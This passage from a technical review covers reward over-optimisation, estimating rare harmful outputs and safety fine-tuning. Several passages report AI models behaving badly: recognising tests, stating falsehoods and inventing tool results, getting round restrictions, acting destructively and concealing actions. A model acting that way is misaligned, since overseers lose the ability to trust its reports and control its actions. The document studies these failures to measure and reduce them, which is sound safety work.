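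Among these reward models, the correlation with the gain in true utility after one epoch was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the starting model's answers. An average of variance and overall accuracy correlated more strongly, at 0.94. The negative figure does not mean that accuracy is harmful, because there were so few reward models and one of them was built to be accurate but slow. In a separate comparison of public reward models, the one with the highest variance raised the proxy reward most, but it was inaccurate and did not raise true utility most.

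Reward variance matters most in short training runs. In longer runs, true utility levelled off sooner with proxy rewards and sometimes fell. Developers therefore need enough reward variance for training to make progress, and a reward model accurate enough among the best answers for that progress to improve true utility.

This is another possible explanation for the rubric results. When two excellent answers tie, the reward gives no reason to prefer either, and refining the rubrics creates a difference between their scores. Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors, so their accuracy figures do not distinguish better judgement from fewer ties. An experiment could compare the refined rubrics with the initial rubrics plus random tie-breaking.

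### What ensembles fix

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, so that a mistake by one has less influence. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 models with different random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each five times as a reward model. They compared two kinds of ensemble, one whose five reward models all came from the same pretrained model and one whose members each came from a different pretrained model.

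Ensembles of reward models helped more when their members had different pretraining. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n with a single large reward model beat the starting model 85.3% of the time, according to a still larger reward model. With an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, the figure was 87.3%, and with different pretraining it was 90%. In reinforcement learning, true quality fell most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members had different pretraining. The method of combining scores, whether the mean, the median or something more cautious, usually made little difference.

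Ensembles of reward models did not help when all their members made the same mistake. For example, after training for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that training on the average of n independently drawn, bounded reward models approaches the result of training on their expected reward, with a difference that shrinks like 1/√n. If the expected reward equals true utility, the ensemble removes over-optimisation in the limit, but otherwise the error that the models share remains. For example, averaging 25 reward models instead of using one divides the typical size of the independent errors by five, but doesn't reduce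 a bias towards lists that all 25 share.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same limit when several language models evaluate solutions to school mathematics problems. Combining their evaluations made the reward smoother, but late in training the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. An ensemble therefore helps most against errors its members don't share, and their agreement is weak evidence that an unusual answer is good.

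### Updating the reward model during training

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the model changes, so that the reward model learns about the answers it now has to score. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold reward is higher by

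b × d × ln k.

Four rounds would add about 1.39bd if the coefficients stay the same and distances add up across rounds. The researchers tested neither assumption. The updates reduce only the part of the loss that b describes, so the ordinary noise that lowers a remains.

New human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, a cheaper method that uses no new human labels. Its reward model also takes as input the internal activations of the model being trained. After each training step, R2M treats the highest-scoring answer in each group as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, then updates only the reward model's final scoring layer and the component that processes the activations.

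R2M raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%. Updating the scoring layer without the activations gave 31.0%, and replacing the activations with random noise gave 25.4%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. The activations therefore seem to contain useful information about quality.

R2M's labels come from the reward model's own scores, so if an answer gets the top score by exploiting an error, the update treats it as the preferred answer and can make the error worse. R2M also adds a training term that spreads the scores within each group further apart. This may speed up learning by increasing reward variance, but it can also widen the lead of an answer that was wrongly scored highest. The gain in held-out accuracy suggests that the reward model improved on typical answers, but this accuracy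 is averaged over all pairs and could miss errors confined to the highest scores. A stronger test would have independent judges check the top-scoring answers at regular intervals during a long run.

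## How often safety-trained models still give harmful answers

Safety training makes harmful answers rare but not impossible. When researchers sent the same harmful requests to five small safety-trained models 10,000 times each, between 18% and 99.5% of the requests got at least one harmful answer, depending on the model. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic in March 2026, OpenAI's automated graders flagged between 4 and 110 responses per 100,000 in each category of disallowed content. Newer methods can estimate much rarer failures from a few hundred samples or forecast them from a small test. The forecasts are often off by a factor of ten or more, and they assume that future queries will resemble the test queries.

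### The argument from scale

As mentioned earlier, a risk of one in a million per query means one harmful answer a day on average at a million queries a day. The chance of at least one on a given day is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 = 63%.

Angell and colleagues treat these two figures as equal, but there would be no harmful answer on 37% of days and two or more on 26%. The chance of at least one harmful answer in a week is 99.9%.

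The average of one failure a day holds whether or not the failures are independent, but the 63% figure requires independence. Suppose requests spread online, so that the million queries come in 10,000 groups of 100, and the model fails on either every query in a group or none of them. The average is still one failure a day, but 99% of days have no failures and the other 1% have a hundred.

If the risks of a harmful answer across a day's queries add up to 1 and the answers are sampled independently, the chance of at least one harmful answer is at least 63%, however unevenly the risk is spread. Users also retry, so the people who want harmful answers will tend to be the ones who get them. At a risk of one in 10,000 per query, someone has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer in 100 attempts and a 63% chance in 10,000.

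The number of harmful answers doesn't measure how much damage they do. In the earlier example of the barking dog, a string of insults and a lethal dose of sedative each count as one harmful answer. An insult a day is a nuisance at most, but usable instructions for a weapon could be a disaster even if a model gave them only once in a year.

Measurement is the weakest part of the argument, because when harmful answers are this rare, a judge's mistakes can outnumber them. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million answers, it flags 90 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. The measured rate is then about 100 times the true rate, and fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't help much unless the developer knows the false alarm rate very precisely. If that rate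 could be anywhere from 0.9% to 1.1%, the range is 20 times as wide as the true rate of harmful answers. People can check the flagged answers by hand, but they won't find the harmful ones that the judge missed.

### The same request, 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues tested models on 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests that models should refuse. They used the requests without jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Each model first gave one greedy answer to each request, always choosing the most probable next token, and then gave 10,000 random answers. A small language model trained as a judge scored how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions. The table gives the share of requests with at least one answer scoring 0.75 or more out of 1.

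| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B can include requests that the model almost always handles safely, so it doesn't mean that the model usually complies. A request with a one-in-10,000 risk of a harmful answer has a 63% chance of being counted. The experiment shows that one answer per request is a poor test. It can even rank models in the wrong order. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it answered more.

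Some of the increase comes from the change of sampling method, since greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token and random sampling sometimes picks less probable ones. False alarms could also contribute. A judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would put 63% of requests in the last column even for a perfectly safe model. The false alarm rate for Olmo was probably lower than that, because if false alarms were spread evenly over requests, a rate above about one in 50,000 would have put more than the observed 17.9% of Olmo's requests in that column. But the judge may wrongly flag another model's refusals more often, so this limit doesn't necessarily apply to Llama.

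These models are also small and were tested without the input and output filters that companies often add to their products, so the percentages are not estimates of how often current commercial systems give harmful answers.

### Importance sampling

Ordinary sampling is an expensive way to measure small risks. With a query risk of one in 10,000, a batch of 500 answers contains no harmful one 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues therefore draw their samples from a deliberately less safe version of the model, which gives harmful answers much more often, and correct for the difference afterwards. For samples x₁ to x_k, the estimate of query risk is

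(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the answer's probability under the original model, and q(xᵢ) is its probability under the less safe version. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Suppose there is only one possible harmful answer, which the original model gives with probability 0.0001 and the less safe version gives with probability 0.2. About 100 of 500 samples from the less safe version will be harmful. Each gets a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's true probability. The typical error is about 9% of that value. Sampling from the original model directly would take 1.25 million answers to be as precise.

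The reduction in samples is smaller in practice because there are many different harmful answers and their weights vary. Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate risks of around one in 10,000.

The estimate is right on average if the less safe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can. But a single estimate can be far off if the two versions differ in which harmful answers they tend to give. Suppose there are two harmful answers, each with a probability of 0.00005 under the original model, and the less safe version gives one 20% of the time and the other 0.01% of the time. In 95% of batches of 500 samples, the second answer never appears, so the estimate is about 0.00005, half the true risk, and nothing in the samples shows that it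 is too low. In most of the remaining batches, the second answer appears once, with a weight of 0.5, and the estimate rises to about 0.00105, ten times the true risk.

Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, but these are noisy. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a true risk of about 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparison also excluded requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answer. It therefore supports the method for risks down to about one in 10,000, but gives little support for some of the smallest estimates, such as five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4.

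Importance sampling also worked on failures other than compliance with harmful requests. For two of the models, the researchers used it to estimate how often leading questions produced flattery or invented facts. It was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest for flattery, the rarer failure on these questions. It requires the exact probability of each answer under both versions, so outsiders can't apply it to a model whose weights are secret.

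### Small changes in wording

A query risk applies only to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective at drawing out harmful answers, and estimated the risk of every version. Many risks changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, which asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the most harmful rewording raised the estimated risk from about one in a million to 19% for Phi-4, and from about one in 8 million to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B.

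Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, but the researchers also found them with ordinary sampling, drawing 100 answers to each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 11% of the requests harmfully at least once with the original wording, and 61% with the rewording that had the highest estimated risk. The shares rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

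A developer therefore needs the distribution of query risk across the wordings that people will actually use. If F(τ) is the fraction of queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a risk above τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if 0.1% of queries have a risk above 10%, then 3,000 new queries have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their reworded requests and accurately predicted the highest risk among the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test because the second set was only slightly more than twice as large as the first, and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both sets.

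The formula also fails when the test set contains no high-risk queries, which is when it is needed most. If no test query has a risk above 10%, the estimated F(10%) is 1, so the predicted chance of meeting such a query is zero for a deployment of any size.

### Extrapolating from a small test

To look beyond the riskiest test query, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. They convert each query risk p into a score,

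ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises from −2.63 for a risk of one in a million to −1.53 for 1% and 0.37 for 50%. For a wide class of distributions, the logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line among the highest scores:

ln(fraction of queries above ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

Setting the fraction to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds, which is a typical score for the riskiest of n queries:

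ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then use the fit to estimate the score for a much larger n and convert that score back to a risk. The paper's last line has the sign of b reversed.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has a risk above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a risk above one in 10,000. The line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5, and gives the following forecasts.

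| Number of queries | Score of the riskiest | Risk of the riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |

On this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies ln p by two thirds. If nothing goes wrong in a test, and its riskiest query would fail only once in 10,000 attempts, the forecast for a deployment of a million queries is that the riskiest one will fail about 7% of the time.

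The forecast is sensitive to the highest scores in the test set. If the second point had been one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for a million queries would be 42%. If it had been one in 100,000, the forecast would be 0.13%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it, because ten is still a small number and the highest points are the noisiest.

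Jones and colleagues also use the same line to forecast the share of queries whose risk exceeds a given level, and the chance that a deployment produces at least one harmful output when each query gets one answer. That chance can be high even if no single query is very risky, because small risks add up over many queries, as in the argument from scale.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments covered ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. For each, a language model wrote 100,000 queries designed to extract harmful information, and the researchers computed the risk of each query for several Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast what would happen in much larger sets, then compared the forecasts with the results. Their baseline assumed that the scores of all queries follow a normal distribution. The table gives the average error in orders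 of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast quantity | Line through the top ten scores | Normal distribution of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a given risk | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the truth, so the rest must have missed by more than a factor of 100 on average. Accuracy improved with larger tests, and 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

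For safety, the direction of the error matters as well as its size. The fitted line underestimated the risk of the riskiest query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. A developer who relied on the normal distribution would therefore be falsely reassured about twice as often. The normal distribution does poorly because it is fitted mostly to ordinary queries, which carry little information about the few riskiest ones.

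In most of these experiments, the researchers computed the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of sampling many answers and judging them. This takes little computation because it uses the model's internal probabilities. But a model can convey the same information in countless other ways, so this probability is far below the true query risk. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and checked whether the answers contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query's risk would exceed 50%. Angell and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to estimate query risk directly for such forecasts, which seems the natural next step.

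Besides harmful requests, Jones and colleagues tested a Claude model with multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. They used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions developers write to adapt a model to a product. When they forecast the highest probability of a misaligned choice, the average error was 0.05 with the fitted line and 0.12 with the normal distribution. A model's multiple-choice answers may poorly predict what it would do with real tools.

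### When extrapolation fails

Extrapolation assumes that the riskiest test queries belong to the same tail as the riskiest queries in deployment. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains an unusual combination of language and formatting that makes the model comply every time. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of including such a query. If it doesn't include one, the fitted line describes only ordinary queries and may extrapolate to a tiny risk, even though a deployment of a million queries would include about ten with the combination. Better curve fitting can't fix this, because the test contains no information about the combination.

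Changes in the queries are a more common problem. Jones and colleagues drew test and deployment queries from the same distribution and varied only their number. But real attackers adapt to refusals, share what works and reword their requests, and the rewording experiments show how much changing a few words can change the risk. Ordinary users also change their behaviour, for example when a new model can do something the old one could not. A forecast that was accurate for the queries used before release may therefore be wrong for those the model receives later.

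Forecasts also become less reliable the further they extrapolate. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, from 100 queries to 90,000. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but going from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion would extend the line over six orders of magnitude. Over that range, a curve too slight to see in the top ten scores could make the forecast very inaccurate.

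The number of sampled answers also limits how small a risk can be measured. If each test query gets 100 answers and nearly all queries produce no harmful ones, most of the measured risks are zero, which leaves too few nonzero values to fit. In their sampling experiment, Jones and colleagues increased the number of answers per query to 500 when fewer than ten queries had a measured risk above zero.

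### Failures for which nobody can find an example

Wu and Hilton (2024) posed an earlier form of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Their models always output the most probable next token, so only the input is random. The task is to estimate how often a random input makes the model produce a particular token, when that probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

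The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight artificial input distributions, such as random fragments of Python code. Running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs gave the true probabilities of the target tokens. Each estimation method then had to approximate these probabilities using only 65,536 runs. The best methods used importance sampling over inputs, which searches for texts that make the target token more likely and then corrects for the search.

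An alternative, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, uses the model's internal state just before it chooses a token. One version splits this state into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Pairing the first part from each run with the second part from every run turns 65,536 real runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This version was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling.

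Wu and Hilton remain interested in the less accurate approach because importance sampling works only if the search finds an input that triggers the failure. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input irreversibly. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. If a model misbehaves only on a secret signal, that signal might be just as hard to find. A reliable estimate could also give developers something to minimise in training. But the experiments covered only single-token outputs, which a developer could block, and inputs whose tokens are independent, unlike those of real text.

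### Models without internal access

Outside researchers usually can't see a commercial model's weights or probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates a small probability without that access by breaking it into a product of larger ones. The paper measures how often prompts make a model write at least 20,000 tokens, a failure that is costly rather than harmful.

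The procedure starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that produce the longest responses. It then makes small random changes to these prompts, accepting a change only if the response is still at least as long as the shortest of the 100, until there are 1,000 prompts again. Each round reaches prompts that are ten times rarer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the cut-offs in three rounds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the final set reached 20,000. The estimated probability of a response that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 responses, and the same number of ordinary samples would have contained about one that long. For GPT-5.4 at its highest setting, the estimate was 1.3%.

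These figures depend heavily on the prompts. The method turns random numbers into strings of 40 tokens using a second language model's vocabulary, and the strings may not make sense. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude. Changing the second model altered some estimates for open-weight models by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues warn against treating any of the figures as rates in deployment.

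Extending the method to harmful answers would need a finely graded measure of harm. Response length lets the procedure measure partial progress, such as reaching 900 tokens on the way to 20,000. If a judge returns only "harmful" or "harmless", the procedure can't rank a thousand refusals by how close the model came to producing a harmful answer.

### Rates that developers report

Developers have real traffic, so they can test models without artificial prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, delete the old model's last response, and have the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then check the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers apply the same graders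 to real traffic and compare the results.

The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 responses. The GPT-5.4 measurements come from about 700,000 conversations in March 2026.

| Flagged behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
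| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning calls untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The model helped with violent wrongdoing in 15.9 of every 100,000 responses, or about one in 6,300. This rate is an average over all conversations, most of which have nothing to do with violence, so the rate among users who ask for such help must be much higher. It excludes business customers, programmers who use the model through its API, conversations with attachments, and users who do not share their data.

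OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, across several releases, the median forecast of a behaviour's rate was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, not to changes in what users asked. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same worked about as well overall as simulation, but simulation gave the closer forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half.

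Grader errors affect every measured rate. A low rate means that few responses were wrongly flagged, since the rate counts every flagged response, but the graders may still have missed many harmful ones. To check for deception, the graders read the model's written reasoning, so they will miss more if future models reason less openly.

OpenAI puts the limit for detecting rare failures at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. If a million conversations contain no failures, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million, or 3,000 failures in a billion conversations.

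Another advantage of real conversations is that models can often recognise artificial tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and about the same share of simulated ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will underestimate how often it gives harmful answers, however many samples the tester draws.

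Anthropic has published rates for agents, which take many steps in a single task. Its *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it made available only to selected organisations in April 2026. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the *System Card*, lists monitoring results in which the model got round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. A completion is one output of the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of them per task. If completions were independent and the model got round restrictions in 0.01% of them, a task with 500 completions would have about a 5% chance of this happening at least once.

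The same summary shows how much the failure rate depends on the test. Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of one set of tests for destructive actions, compared with 25.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5. In another set, where the tester wrote the beginning of the model's output, Mythos Preview acted destructively 18% to 25% of the time. Neither set of tests measures how often the model acts destructively in ordinary use.

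Developers also have to judge how much damage the failures could do. In a risk assessment, Anthropic reports that it has seen a model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions in rare cases concealed what they were doing. It still rates the overall risk as very low, though higher than before, because it does not think this tendency makes seriously harmful actions much more likely. Counting flagged responses cannot test that judgement, because a count does not measure how severe the failures are.

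## Training against rare failures instead of the average

A model's average safety can stay almost the same while its answers to a small share of prompts get much worse. Some newer methods therefore limit how many prompts get worse, or train on the worst outcomes instead of all of them. In small experiments, these methods usually improve the lower tail, but they sometimes make the model less useful. The worst outcomes are typically defined as the bottom 5% or more, so the methods do little about one-in-a-million failures. Another method trains a model so that developers can forecast its rare failures, but this alone does not make them rarer.

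### Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety

Companies often fine-tune models that another developer has already trained for safety. This can undo some of the safety training even if the new data contain nothing harmful. *SafeGene* (2026) measured the effect in five model families. On average, harmful requests succeeded 32.2% of the time before fine-tuning on ordinary tasks and 39.9% afterwards. Adding a reusable safety component lowered the rate to 28.4% with no loss of task accuracy, so learning a new task need not make a model less safe.

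*RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training on only school mathematics made Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B substantially less safe, though harmful data did more damage. The choice of ordinary examples also matters. When *DataShield* (2026) kept only the thousand examples it rated least damaging, the fine-tuned models stayed safe and were safer than the originals in some tests. Simpler filters are less useful because, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out, the damaging examples look harmless and pass checks for toxic text.

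*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up shifted safety scores by surprising amounts. A single before-and-after comparison is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning reduces safety, but the same effect has appeared across many models and datasets. The averages also don't show how the damage is spread across requests. A rise of eight percentage points could mean that every request became slightly riskier or that a few became much riskier.

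### What a good average can hide

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) measures the loss of safety on each prompt separately. Each safety prompt has a stored safe answer, and the degradation is the drop in that answer's log-probability during fine-tuning. A degradation of 2 nats means the model has become 7.4 times less likely to give that answer.

Suppose a developer tests 100 safety prompts. Fine-tuning improves 90 of them by 0.2 nats each and makes the other 10 worse by 2 nats each. The average degradation is (10 × 2 − 90 × 0.2)/100 = 0.02 nats, so the model would pass a limit of 0.05 nats on the average, even though it has become much less safe on a tenth of the prompts.

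The paper's proposition shows that a limit on average degradation can allow large degradation on some prompts even when no other prompts improve. If degradation is never negative and its average may be at most μ, degradation can exceed a threshold τ on a fraction α of prompts whenever α × τ is less than μ. The proof sets degradation just above τ on that fraction and to zero on all other prompts. For example, if average degradation is limited to 0.25 nats, a tenth of prompts can get worse by 2.5 nats.

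A limit on average degradation still offers some protection. If degradation is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that at most a fraction μ/τ of prompts can degrade by τ or more. A limit of 0.05 would then allow at most 2.5% of prompts to get worse by at least 2 nats. In the example with 100 prompts, the share is 10% because small improvements on easy prompts, which count as negative degradation, cancel large losses on others.

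### Limiting how many prompts get worse

Entesari and Fazlyab replace the average with a chance constraint:

share of safety prompts with degradation above τ ≤ α.

A training algorithm cannot use this share directly. It is a count, and a tiny change to the model's weights usually leaves a count unchanged, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The paper therefore replaces the count with a ramp. A prompt with degradation Δ contributes

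max(0, 1 + β(Δ − τ)).

The ramp is at least 1 when Δ exceeds τ and is never negative, so its average is at least the share of cases where Δ exceeds τ. Keeping the average below α therefore also keeps that share below α.

The main experiments use τ = 0.1, β = 10 and α = 0.05. With these values the ramp simplifies to 10 × max(0, Δ), and the constraint limits average degradation to 0.005 nats, counting every improvement as zero. In the example above, this average is 0.2 nats, 40 times the limit. So in practice the method still constrains an average, but improvements cannot offset losses. The constraint is much stricter than the nominal 5%, since it is broken if just one prompt in 100 gets worse by 0.6 nats. It gives no extra weight to the worst failures, because every nat lost counts the same, whereas an exponential function, which the paper also discusses, would weight them more heavily.

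At each step, the algorithm computes the ordinary fine-tuning update and uses it unchanged if it satisfies the safety constraint. Otherwise, it makes the smallest correction needed to satisfy the constraint. For example, if the model is exactly at the constraint's limit and part of the update would harm safety while the rest would not affect it, the algorithm removes the first part and keeps the second. The algorithm is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint only with exact gradients, but the experiments estimated them from ten safety examples at a time.

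Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and three tasks. Half of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, which is a much harsher test than ordinary data. A classifier then scored each model's answers to 700 harmful prompts for harm from 0 to 1 and flagged those above 0.4. The table shows the results for Qwen 3.5 4B after training on school mathematics. The seven other defences in the comparison include SafeGrad, which removes conflicts between the task update and a safety update, and SafeLoRA, which adjusts the finished update using directions associated with safety training.

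| Training | Flagged answers | 90th percentile of harm score | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training only | 35.0% | 0.738 | 17.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7% | 0.945 | 63.3% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5% | 0.894 | 54.2% |
| SafeLoRA | 35.8% | 0.720 | 13.5% |
| Chance constraint | 36.0% | 0.780 | 26.7% |

The chance constraint kept harm close to its starting level, and the model still learned some mathematics, though far less than with ordinary fine-tuning. On easier tasks, the constraint reduced performance only slightly. The same model classified film reviews with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, and flagged answers fell from 54.6% to 34.0%.

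There is less evidence that the benefit comes from focusing on the tail. SafeLoRA had a lower 90th-percentile harm score than the chance constraint on all three tasks with both Qwen models. The main comparison also lacks the most informative baseline, a constraint on the average enforced with the same gradient correction, so it remains possible that the benefit comes mainly from the correction.

Since the constraint measures change from a starting model, it also preserves that model's faults. The safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B already gave flagged answers to 79% of the harmful prompts, and fine-tuning under the constraint left the figure about the same.

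### Conditional value at risk

A chance constraint limits how often failures occur, but not how bad they are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, accounts for severity. The CVaR at level α is the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes.

Suppose a model's ten answers receive rewards of −8, −2, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8. Their mean is 3. The CVaR is −8 at the 10% level, −5 at 20% and −0.4 at 50%, and at 100% it equals the mean. A steadier model with rewards of 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 has a lower mean (2.3) but a much better CVaR at 20% (0.5). If the first model's worst reward fell from −8 to −80, it would still have two negative rewards, but its CVaR at 20% would fall from −5 to −41.

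An equivalent formula is easier to optimise:

CVaR = maximum over η of [η − (1/α) × average of max(η − reward, 0)].

Here η is an adjustable threshold. With α = 0.2 and η = −2, only the reward of −8 is below the threshold, by 6. The average shortfall over the ten answers is 0.6, so the formula gives −2 − 0.6/0.2 = −5, as before. Training can adjust η and the model together, without sorting the answers.

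Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) describe an early application to language models, dating from 2024, in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. They sample answers to a batch of prompts and eventually update the model only on those with the lowest rewards. Doing this from the start would give the model few successes to learn from, so they begin with the whole batch and gradually drop the better answers.

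In one task, GPT-2 had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −1.16 after ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. The risk-averse model was slightly worse at predicting real positive reviews, with a perplexity of 47.4 compared with 44.3 (lower is better). With the larger GPT-J, the sentiment score improved from −1.51 to −1.11, though this result comes from a single training run.

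The tail in this work consists largely of difficult prompts. Each batch contains one answer to each of many prompts, so the lowest rewards come mostly from prompts that often lead to bad answers. A rare harmful answer to an ordinary prompt would seldom appear in the batch.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) define CVaR separately for each prompt, which is closer to the idea of query risk. Their model also takes the risk level α as an input, so a developer can make it more or less cautious without retraining it. They compared it with models trained by the 2024 method at fixed risk levels. The main experiments used Pythia 70M, a very small model. Higher scores are better in every row.

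| Score | Trained on worst 10% | Trained on worst 90% | Adjustable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 | 8.54 |
| Harmlessness, worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 | 9.19 |
| Positive reviews, worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Positive reviews, worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Low toxicity, worst 20% | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.105 |
| Low toxicity, worst 80% | −0.086 | −0.094 | −0.083 |

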